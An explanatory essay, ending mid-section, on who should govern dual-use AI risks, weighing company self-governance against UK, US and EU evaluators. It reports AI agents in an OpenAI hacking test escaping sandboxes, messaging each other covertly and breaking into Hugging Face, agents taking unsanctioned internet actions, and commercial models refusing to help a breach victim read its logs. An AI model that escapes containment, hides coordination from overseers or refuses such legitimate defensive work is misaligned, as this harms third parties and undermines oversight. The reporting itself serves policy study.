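# Companies, researchers and civil society in governing dual-use AI risks

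## The case for governance beyond governments

AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards, company policies and outside pressure that shapes how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with dual-use systems, which developers build for civilian work such as writing software or designing drugs, but which other people can use to break into networks or make weapons. Protecting the public from such dangers is normally the state's job. But the most advanced research takes place mostly inside private firms, so some writers conclude that companies, researchers and civil society groups have to do part of that job. These writers disagree about how large that part should be and how long it should last.

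### Dual-use technology and two kinds of non-state actor

The term "dual-use" has a narrow sense and a broad one. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Arms control specialists still apply it to technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates, it covers anything made for a good purpose that can also be used in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The broad sense fits most AI cases better because it includes misuse by non-military users, such as a criminal gang using a chatbot.

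Researchers use AI tools to design proteins and viral vectors (viruses altered to carry genetic material into cells) in the hope of developing new treatments. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, warns that the same tools could help someone modify a pathogen to spread more easily or kill more often. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed that generative AI used in drug discovery could design new toxic molecules. They also cite an actual cybercrime, which Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025. Criminals had used Claude to run parts of an extortion scheme, in which the model selected data to steal, set ransom amounts and wrote the threatening notes.

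Many products can also be used to cause harm. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of Toyota pick-up trucks, which the terrorist organisation ISIS favoured. They think AI differs because it lets less skilled people do sophisticated harm, lets them do it at greater scale, and might create new kinds of harm. Experts disagree about how far this is true. When Boulanin and colleagues asked a small group of experts whether generative AI had introduced new threats, nine of fourteen said yes for the digital domain and three of eleven said yes for the physical domain. AI researchers tend to worry that a model reduces the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, while biosecurity specialists tend to answer that intent, money and practical capability matter too. This disagreement affects governance because people need some view of what deserves concern before they can detect a "concerning"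 development.

In security writing, "non-state actor" usually means an attacker. Chan, for example, lists individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations. The term can also mean a company, university, professional body, nonprofit or campaign that helps to manage the danger, which is how this section uses it. The Claude extortion scheme involved both kinds of actor, since criminals carried it out and Anthropic reported them.

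### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments cannot reliably detect concerning developments in AI.
2. Regulation and treaties take longer to make than the technology takes to change.
3. Both are politicised, so that interests unrelated to the danger shape them or block them.
4. Non-state actors have the access, skill and speed that governments lack.
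5. Non-state actors will use these advantages in the public interest.

Companies, researchers and civil society must therefore help govern dual-use AI risks through what scholars call private governance, meaning rules, checks or restrictions that non-state actors set and apply themselves.

Each premise rules out an objection. Governments that spotted dangers early could often use powers they already hold, even if ordinary lawmaking is slow, and late detection would matter less if they could write rules quickly. More experts and better-staffed agencies might make government faster and better informed, but premise 3, on politicisation, gives reason to doubt that anyone will fund them. These points show only that there is a gap. The argument also needs the claim about access and skill to show that non-state actors can fill the gap, and the claim about the public interest to show that it is wise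 to let them.

The premises on detection, speed and capability are empirical, since they can be checked against records of who noticed a danger first and how long a law took. The premise on politics is partly empirical and partly a value judgement. A policy reversal is a matter of record, but calling it "politicised" implies that it should have rested on something else, and elected governments are political by design. Premise 5 is a prediction about behaviour, so evidence bears on it, but it also needs somebody to decide what the public interest is. Who should decide is a question of democratic legitimacy, which becomes acute when a company restricts what an army may do with its product. The word "must" in the conclusion adds another value judgement, that the danger is grave enough to give somebody a duty to act.

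### How well the premises hold up

AI developers can know far more about their own systems than anyone else does, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. For example, Anthropic, which withheld its model Mythos over cybersecurity risks, was the first to learn what the model could do, and its executives could choose whom to brief. The underlying capacity is also lopsided. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

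Those figures show who has the capacity, but not what governments fail to catch. A tax office employs far fewer accountants than the firms it audits, yet it still catches fraud because it can legally demand their books. The US government's evaluator of AI systems, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by contrast, works through voluntary agreements with developers. Governments' apparent lack of expertise may therefore be partly a lack of legal power.

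In a reply to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon observes that inspectors have a harder time with computers and biology labs than with traditional weaponry, because they take up little space and look ordinary from outside. Koonin also treats verification as a hard constraint, but on any governance regime, which would include private ones. A company can watch its own model closely and still know little about a rival's, or about what someone does with a model that anyone can download. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, drew a different lesson on the Lawfare podcast. He wants independent evaluation that gives laboratories, governments and the public something like the same information, and more voices from outside both the laboratories and the governments. On that view, the remedy is to narrow the information gap, which handing authority to the better-informed side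 would not do.

Premise 2 rests on the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules meant to govern it. A legislature might spend three years on a law about chatbots and then find that the products have become agents that act on their own. Wheeler (2023) contrasted the "torrid pace" of AI with the "torpid processes" that protect the public. He included private oversight among the systems that cannot keep up, so his argument may also count against private governance.

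Regulation has often come long after a harm was known. Hydraulic miners in California tore up the land around the Sacramento Valley with jets of water. Mark Twain was describing the damage by 1872, but the practice continued until a court order effectively ended it in 1884, as the L.A. Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) recounts. The column also describes black lung, which physicians identified in the mid-19th century, although federal oversight of the coal dust that causes it began only in 1969. Coal dust changed little in that time, so fast-moving technology is unlikely to explain the delay. The example is therefore better evidence that politics obstructs regulation than that technology changes too fast for regulators.

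Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard such "presidential regulation" as less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statute. A Lawfare article on the same events suggests that neither the developers nor the government thought the improvised approach was working. The episode is evidence against premise 2 if the premise means that states cannot act in time, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they cannot make durable rules in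 time.

It also supports the premise about politics. Hatheway describes an administration that spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety frameworks and then, in May 2026, was weighing a federal review of new models before release. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, complain that political and industry leaders have "toggled back and forth" between promoting AI, leaving the industry to regulate itself and demanding strict approvals before deployment. Boulanin and colleagues describe a less visible version of the problem in diplomacy, where two sets of talks largely left out civilian systems with military consequences. They say negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital policy, mostly omitted the weaponisation of civilian AI because military uses were beyond their scope, while the talks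 on autonomous weapons covered only military AI.

But AI companies also influence the politics. The L.A. Times column accuses the AI industry of welcoming only regulation it has designed itself, and quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in favour of a "lighter touch". If lobbying is one reason the state acts slowly or erratically, then the politicisation of government is also evidence against premise 5, about the good behaviour of non-state actors.

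The premise that non-state actors have access and skill looks strongest for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It is weaker elsewhere. University researchers depend on corporate partnerships for computing power, Hatheway notes, and small firms told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. Even at the frontier, a company can know its model well without knowing how to judge its dangers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, states that "no institution, public or private, has done frontier evaluation at scale". So non-state actors as a group do not have access, skill and speed, and few have both access and independence.

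The remaining premise, premise 5, can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose two companies each have a model that might help attackers. Each does best if it releases its model while its rival waits, and worst if it waits while its rival releases. Releasing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both release, even though both would prefer that both wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all showed restraint but each gains by not showing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to the AI companies in July 2026, when more than 1,200 of their employees had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development.

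Competitors have escaped this trap before, and American nuclear power is an often-cited example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each firm inspect the others' plants. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, so one careless operator threatened all the others. The same article calls AI firms "hostages of one another".

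*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (L.A. Times, 2026), whose author sits on the institute's advisory board, credits the nuclear scheme's success to the industry's own experts. This is good support for the premise about skill. But he writes that firms in self-regulating industries act less from altruism than from fear of disaster and the knowledge that government might otherwise impose something worse, and he doubts that the US government can still make that threat credibly. This is awkward for the whole argument, because a weaker state increases the need for private governance but leaves less reason to expect firms to govern themselves responsibly.

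### Substitute, stopgap or complement

People who accept some or all of the premises draw three different conclusions that are easily confused. Private governance might be a substitute for the state, a stopgap until public rules arrive, or a lasting complement to those rules.

Governance by non-state actors could be a substitute for government, a stopgap or a complement, and the case for each rests on different premises. The case for a substitute requires all five premises, including a strong form of the one about the public interest, because no one else would step in when companies fail. The case for a stopgap depends mainly on the premise about speed. It also assumes that governments will eventually catch up, so anyone who believes that politics will permanently block legislation cannot consistently call private rules temporary. A complement requires non-state actors to keep an advantage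 in access or skill, but it can work even if their motives are mixed, provided there is a public backstop, meaning a law, a regulator or a credible threat of either, to punish failure.

Few people defend self-governance as a complete substitute for government regulation. An essay in City Journal comes close, arguing that self-regulation offers the best prospect for sensible measures. In *Slippery slop*, Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, attributes a similar view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying he wants companies to police themselves under an antitrust exemption. She objects that the United States has successfully regulated technologies from railways to nuclear energy, and that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI firms. She also recalls that Meta began self-governance initiatives around 2018 and that jury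 trials later revealed the company was concealing evidence of harm to children and teenagers. Her history is a fair warning about premise 5, but her account of Amodei is less fair, because he has also called for binding regulation, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside testing of frontier models before release.

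Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends company commitments as a stopgap. Premature regulation could be ill-conceived, he argues, while a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He proposes that companies adopt rough commitments early, of the form "if a model can do this, we will add that safeguard", and revise them as they learn, much as a software firm ships a basic product and improves it. He acknowledges that these commitments will often be vague and poorly justified, and suggests that critics focus instead on how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. This is a sensible test of whether a company is learning, but it does little to stop the company from weakening a commitment that becomes expensive.

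Most serious proposals would complement government regulation. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, in which independent technical experts would review AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). That authority is a private body that regulates US brokerage firms and derives its power from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Fathomai's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* makes the clearest case for dividing the work between private bodies and government. It argues that private actors can close a technical gap because they have the knowledge and can adapt, but that only government can legitimately decide which risks a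 society accepts, because that is a question of values. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, thinks Hassabis's plan would give companies too much influence over how the body is run and financed.

The RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research institution, has given the most detailed account of what non-state actors might do. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) start from the judgement that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. They reviewed selected literature, interviewed practitioners in business and civil society, and observed five tabletop exercises (structured games in which participants play through a scenario). From this they derive three roles for non-state actors.

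Organisations outside government could play three roles in governing AI risks. The first is to manage technical and operational risk during development and deployment. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that deploy AI in high-risk settings could maintain a separate risk function, set formal routes for escalating concerns, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its use. Smaller firms could start by naming an executive in charge, listing their AI uses, roughly sorting those uses by risk, and setting procedures for a human to override the system. The second role is to shape incentives. Large buyers, investors, insurers and industry consortia could write safety criteria into procurement and due diligence. The third role is social. Employers, unions, philanthropies, professional bodies and community organisations could plan for changes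 in work, pay for retraining, strengthen local resilience and give people credible information about AI.

The role of buyers and insurers is the most interesting of these for the overall argument because it does not depend on goodwill. A developer that loses a contract over poor safety practice has a reason to improve whether or not it cares about the public. However, the interviews and games behind the framework can only show what practitioners consider useful and feasible, not whether a safety case or an insurance clause prevents an attack. RAND describes the results as "early findings" in its subtitle.

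Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), emphasize responsible innovation, in which a team identifies a project's risks and benefits during research and design, judges how likely and how large they are, and adjusts or limits what it builds to reduce harm. For a drug-discovery tool, that might mean asking before publication whether the model could be used to find poisons instead. The method appeals because it works on any system and does not require experts to agree on which danger is worst. The SIPRI team, which drew on more than 200 experts and on dialogues, roundtables and workshops held between 2022 and 2025, believes that using it systematically could prevent or reduce most of the risks it surveyed.

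However, SIPRI concludes that self-governance will not be sufficient. Progress has been uneven among both companies and universities, which SIPRI attributes to a collective action problem. A firm that checks its models carefully bears the cost alone, while a careless rival can still release a dangerous one. SIPRI therefore wants governments to intervene and coordinate internationally so that minimum standards apply to everyone. An article in Lawfare makes the same diagnosis and proposes self-regulatory organisations under federal supervision. SIPRI sees responsible innovation as a first step that developers can take now, and wants the state to ensure that they are not put at a disadvantage by taking it.

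Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes the objection more forcefully. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) asks how to ensure that AI laboratories make decisions in the public interest, which premise 5 assumes they will. In Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Blair Levin (2024) expected that without enforceable standards that apply uniformly, there would be a "race to the bottom" in which some enterprises cut corners for profit and the rest of society is harmed. Wheeler still sees a role for non-state actors. The scheme in Wheeler and Levin (2024) combines a supervised process for developing standards, a market that rewards firms for exceeding them, and continuing oversight of compliance. He objects to giving companies the final say. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact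 is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argues that the voluntary accord President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026 leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

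## What government evaluators can see of frontier models

The claim that governments cannot reliably detect concerning developments in AI predates the current generation of models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that officials had too little detailed and timely information about the technology. Companies could therefore release potentially harmful systems into mostly unregulated markets, and governments found out afterwards. Officials who wanted to learn about the field tended to convene experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard. Clark worked for an AI developer, so he had better access to information about the technology than governments did.

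Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build the missing capacity to measure and monitor AI systems themselves. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, such as how well a system performs some task, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. Their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Gender Shades had built on earlier NIST data and methods, so public and private work supported each other. Whittlestone and Clark were happy for universities and contractors to do part of the work, provided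 the state set the objectives and kept the core data.

The same method could give early warning of dual-use dangers. If officials tracked published research and saw AI for attacking computer systems advancing faster than AI for defending them, they could fund defence before the attacks came. But Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to look only at what an ordinary customer could buy, and in a footnote they ruled out privileged access to company information. That is no longer enough, because when Anthropic withheld Mythos, no official could have learned what the model did by reading papers or paying for a subscription.

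They also predicted that if governments ignored them, releases would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, uninformed lawmaking. This is a fair description of Washington in June 2026, although no law resulted. They expected private money to fill the information gap with measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. This prediction is harder to judge. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with, as Hatheway notes, but it also publishes its findings, and calling its interests commercial would be unfair.

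### What an evaluator needs

A government evaluator needs skilled staff and salaries high enough to recruit and keep them. It also needs computing power, though far less than a developer, because testing a model takes much less than training one. It needs access to the model, preferably before release. For a few dangers it also needs secret knowledge, the only one of these resources that states have and companies mostly lack.

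Evaluators can learn more about a model when they have more access to it. An evaluator who asks the public version of a chatbot how to alter a pathogen will probably get a refusal. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that question, but not what the model could tell someone who got around it. To learn that, the evaluator needs a version with the safeguards weakened or removed. If the model runs only on the company's servers, only the company can supply that version. To learn how a model behaves over a long task, an evaluator also needs a record of everything it did.

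Secret knowledge matters most for weapons. If a model produced a plausible design for part of a nuclear device, few people at an AI company could say whether it would work. The specialists who could are in government weapons programmes and may not discuss it. Whittlestone and Clark recognised that some security monitoring would depend on classified data that only governments hold. So although a company knows its model better than the state does, the state may know better which of the model's answers are dangerous and who is trying to get them.

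### Britain's AI Security Institute

The main counterexample to the premise is the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing resources worth over £1 billion. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

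These appointments show that the state can recruit people who know how frontier laboratories work. Hatheway observes that universities cannot match what AI companies offer, and a government department presumably cannot either, but AISI can offer influence. Leung is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and an AI Security Institute job advertisement from August 2026, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, promises "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office. However, a few senior hires do not prove that the institute can keep a hundred engineers for a decade.

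AISI's tests in 2026 are better evidence than its staff list. In April it had Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then giving only to selected partners, attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, chance could plausibly explain the difference, so the apparent improvement deserves less weight than the fact that the model could finish at all. The simulation also doesn't show how the model would do against a real network whose owners were watching for intruders.

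Even with those caveats, a government team had measured a dangerous capability in a model that the public could not use. Anthropic knew first, but the government knew within the same month that the company announced the model's restricted release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. AISI tested again in May, an example of what Whittlestone and Clark called monitoring. Repeat testing matters because a single test covers only one version of a model, and developers keep replacing versions.

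In its July test, the institute studied what AI agents do when left to work on their own. Over 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. An evaluator who scores only the result of a task can easily miss such behaviour. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may make the correct booking but also make a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who reads the whole sequence of steps will notice. The July result also suggests that testing agents is itself risky, since these actions reached systems outside the laboratory.

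AISI has the skill to find dangerous capabilities and behaviour, but no legal right to access models. It tests models because developers agree to provide them, and it could do little more than complain if a developer refused or sent a version that differed from the product.

### The US center and the plan to vet models

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are based in the United States, but the country spends far less than Britain on testing their models. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the center's parent institute, is now its acting director. In August members of Congress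 began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports. By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Two former officials also told the agency that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money, and both could be right. A 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

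CAISI is small, but it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models and some of models with reduced safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). All of this access came through agreements with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated the terms, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists evaluation before release among the purposes of the new agreements.

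Such agreements cover only the companies that sign them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the earlier agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. Evaluators need nobody's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI has assessed one of them, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Evaluators get full access to an open-weight model, but often only after its release, when nobody can withdraw it.

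The center's job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It works with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which hold the classified knowledge. The center is also meant to be the industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, an awkward duty for a body that is supposed to judge that technology impartially.

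CAISI makes up for some of its staff shortage by using outside expertise. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark it had built with the center, with 600 questions on work that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports results for roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored around 67 percent. More worryingly, models that identified a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The partnership gives the government a test it might have struggled to write alone, but the test comes from a firm that does business with the companies being examined.

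The federal review that the Trump administration was weighing in May 2026 might have given officials much more access. Under one option Hatheway describes, the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House cyber office and the director of national intelligence would oversee the review, but an unfavourable result would not necessarily stop a release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. The version he signed on 2 June gave officials 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the original proposal, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

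The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer may let officials examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. The developer can decline at any stage, and a separate clause bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

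According to the Congressional Research Service, this scheme could miss dangers if major developers do not take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The order also relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for the work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but had not published it by September.

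De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. She points out that export-control officials have long published the technical thresholds that trigger their rules, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while keeping their methods of assessment classified. They could do something similar for AI, so that a company would know whether it faced a review. She also doubts how voluntary the process has been. In June, while officials were drafting the framework, Anthropic's newest models were shut down under export controls for nineteen days, and De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. If so, American officials have more access in practice than the order gives them, but that access depends on a threat that a later administration might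 not make, or might make for worse reasons.

Another difficulty is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already do classified work for the Defense Department, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but it would let a government short of experts find them outside the civil service without relying on the companies it wants to examine.

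Congress may also want more information about frontier models. Democrats won both houses in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them promise investigations of AI companies. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify, but it is a poor way to test a model before release.

### The EU's power to demand answers

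The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. The office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information by a deadline. If the answers are inadequate, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

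The EU issued its first binding requests for information in August 2026, when these enforcement powers took effect. This is a significant change for the premise about detection, because a company that loses some goodwill by ignoring AISI may lose a great deal of money by ignoring the AI Office.

However, a request for information produces documents written by the company. Somebody at the office still has to notice what is missing from them, and perhaps run the model to check. Whittlestone and Clark warned of a version of this problem while the Act was still a proposal. Unless governments actively helped set standards for assessment, they argued, companies would capture them and "mark their own work". The office can appoint outside experts, which helps if it can find some with no ties to the developers.

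The EU also has less access to secret knowledge. It has no weapons laboratories, and national security remains the responsibility of its member states. If the office wanted to know whether a model's answer about a nuclear device was dangerous, it would have to ask a government such as France's. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the EU market, so it is less useful for examining a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

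### Expertise or access

Premise 1 is wrong if it means that governments cannot acquire the expertise. Britain acquired it for £66 million a year, a small sum for a rich state. American weakness in this area looks like a choice. The United States gives its evaluator $10 million, lost two of the evaluator's directors in a few months and stopped publishing the results.

Some of what government evaluators don't know about frontier models is unknown to everyone. Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A company's engineers may know their model well and still have no reliable way to predict what it will do over several hours of unsupervised work. Solving that problem requires research, and handing responsibility to the companies would not provide it.

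A government that has already paid for expertise is limited mostly by its access to models. Companies decide which models AISI and CAISI see, in what version and how early. That has worked reasonably well so far, perhaps because the leading developers wanted the tests or feared what might follow if they refused. It would probably work worst with the developer that most needed watching, since a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse access. Fixing this requires a law, rather than more money or better recruitment. The law would need to give evaluators a right to access the model before release, including a version without safeguards, and set a penalty large enough to make refusal expensive.

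On paper, the EU has come closest to a law giving government evaluators a right of access to frontier models, and its remaining problem is more likely to be a lack of expertise. Britain has expert staff but no such law. The United States needs both money and legislation, though its weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies hold secret knowledge that the EU's AI Office cannot match. None of the three combines strong staff, a right of access and secret knowledge in one place.

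Most countries have none of these advantages. A government without an institute learns about frontier models from what companies, journalists and foreign evaluators choose to publish, so it loses more than Washington does when CAISI stops publishing. Small EU members are better off, because the AI Office can make demands on their behalf. Elsewhere, a government could do much of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, such as testing products already on sale against existing datasets, and could download and examine open-weight models. This would catch some bias and perhaps some dangerous open models, but it would not have revealed what Mythos could do. Premise 1 is close to true for these governments, and they have the most reason to rely on companies and independent researchers. They also have the least influence over the companies, because a developer that would hesitate to give up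 the European market may hardly notice losing a small one.

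## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and who detected them

Government evaluators see the models that developers choose to show them. In 2026 governments also had a chance to notice danger by detecting break-ins, because AI agents under test or in training got into other organisations' computers, including some belonging to the Australian government. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands and visit websites as well as write text. No government appears to have noticed any of these break-ins before a company or a journalist did. The companies' own record is mixed, since OpenAI missed warnings for weeks before the worst incident and took a month to tell Australia about another.

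### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a US company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were taking an OpenAI hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities, and it relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to contain them. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack came from that group.

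The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. On 8 July they found a way to leave each other messages, and they also reached the internet. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and by 13 July they had run code on dozens of servers, taken credentials and copied some private data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from noise, flagged the intrusion early the following week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible.

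During the investigation, Hugging Face wanted AI help reading a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial frontier models it tried refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that the US government's evaluators had assessed. The refusals show that a restriction designed to prevent misuse can slow down the people responding to it. Hugging Face did not regard them as an argument against safety filters, and they are not a strong one.

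OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, when it asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. Two days later a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, and staff began stopping the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies identified the source within a day of comparing their evidence, and OpenAI went public about the incident on 21 July.

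Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI could have known much sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal server. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level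 control of the server, so they took it offline and tightened the controls. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

The leaders who ran the July response did not understand what the message board meant, although their colleagues had seen it twice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. If the on-call staff had stopped the test in June, the attack would probably not have happened, at least not then.

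This complicates the claim that companies have the access, skill and speed that governments lack. OpenAI had all the access it needed and employed people able to interpret the evidence. But it had an information gap of its own, because the people who had seen the message board and the people who could halt the tests did not have the same understanding of the situation.

Shutting the model down also took time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but it then found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July.

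### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

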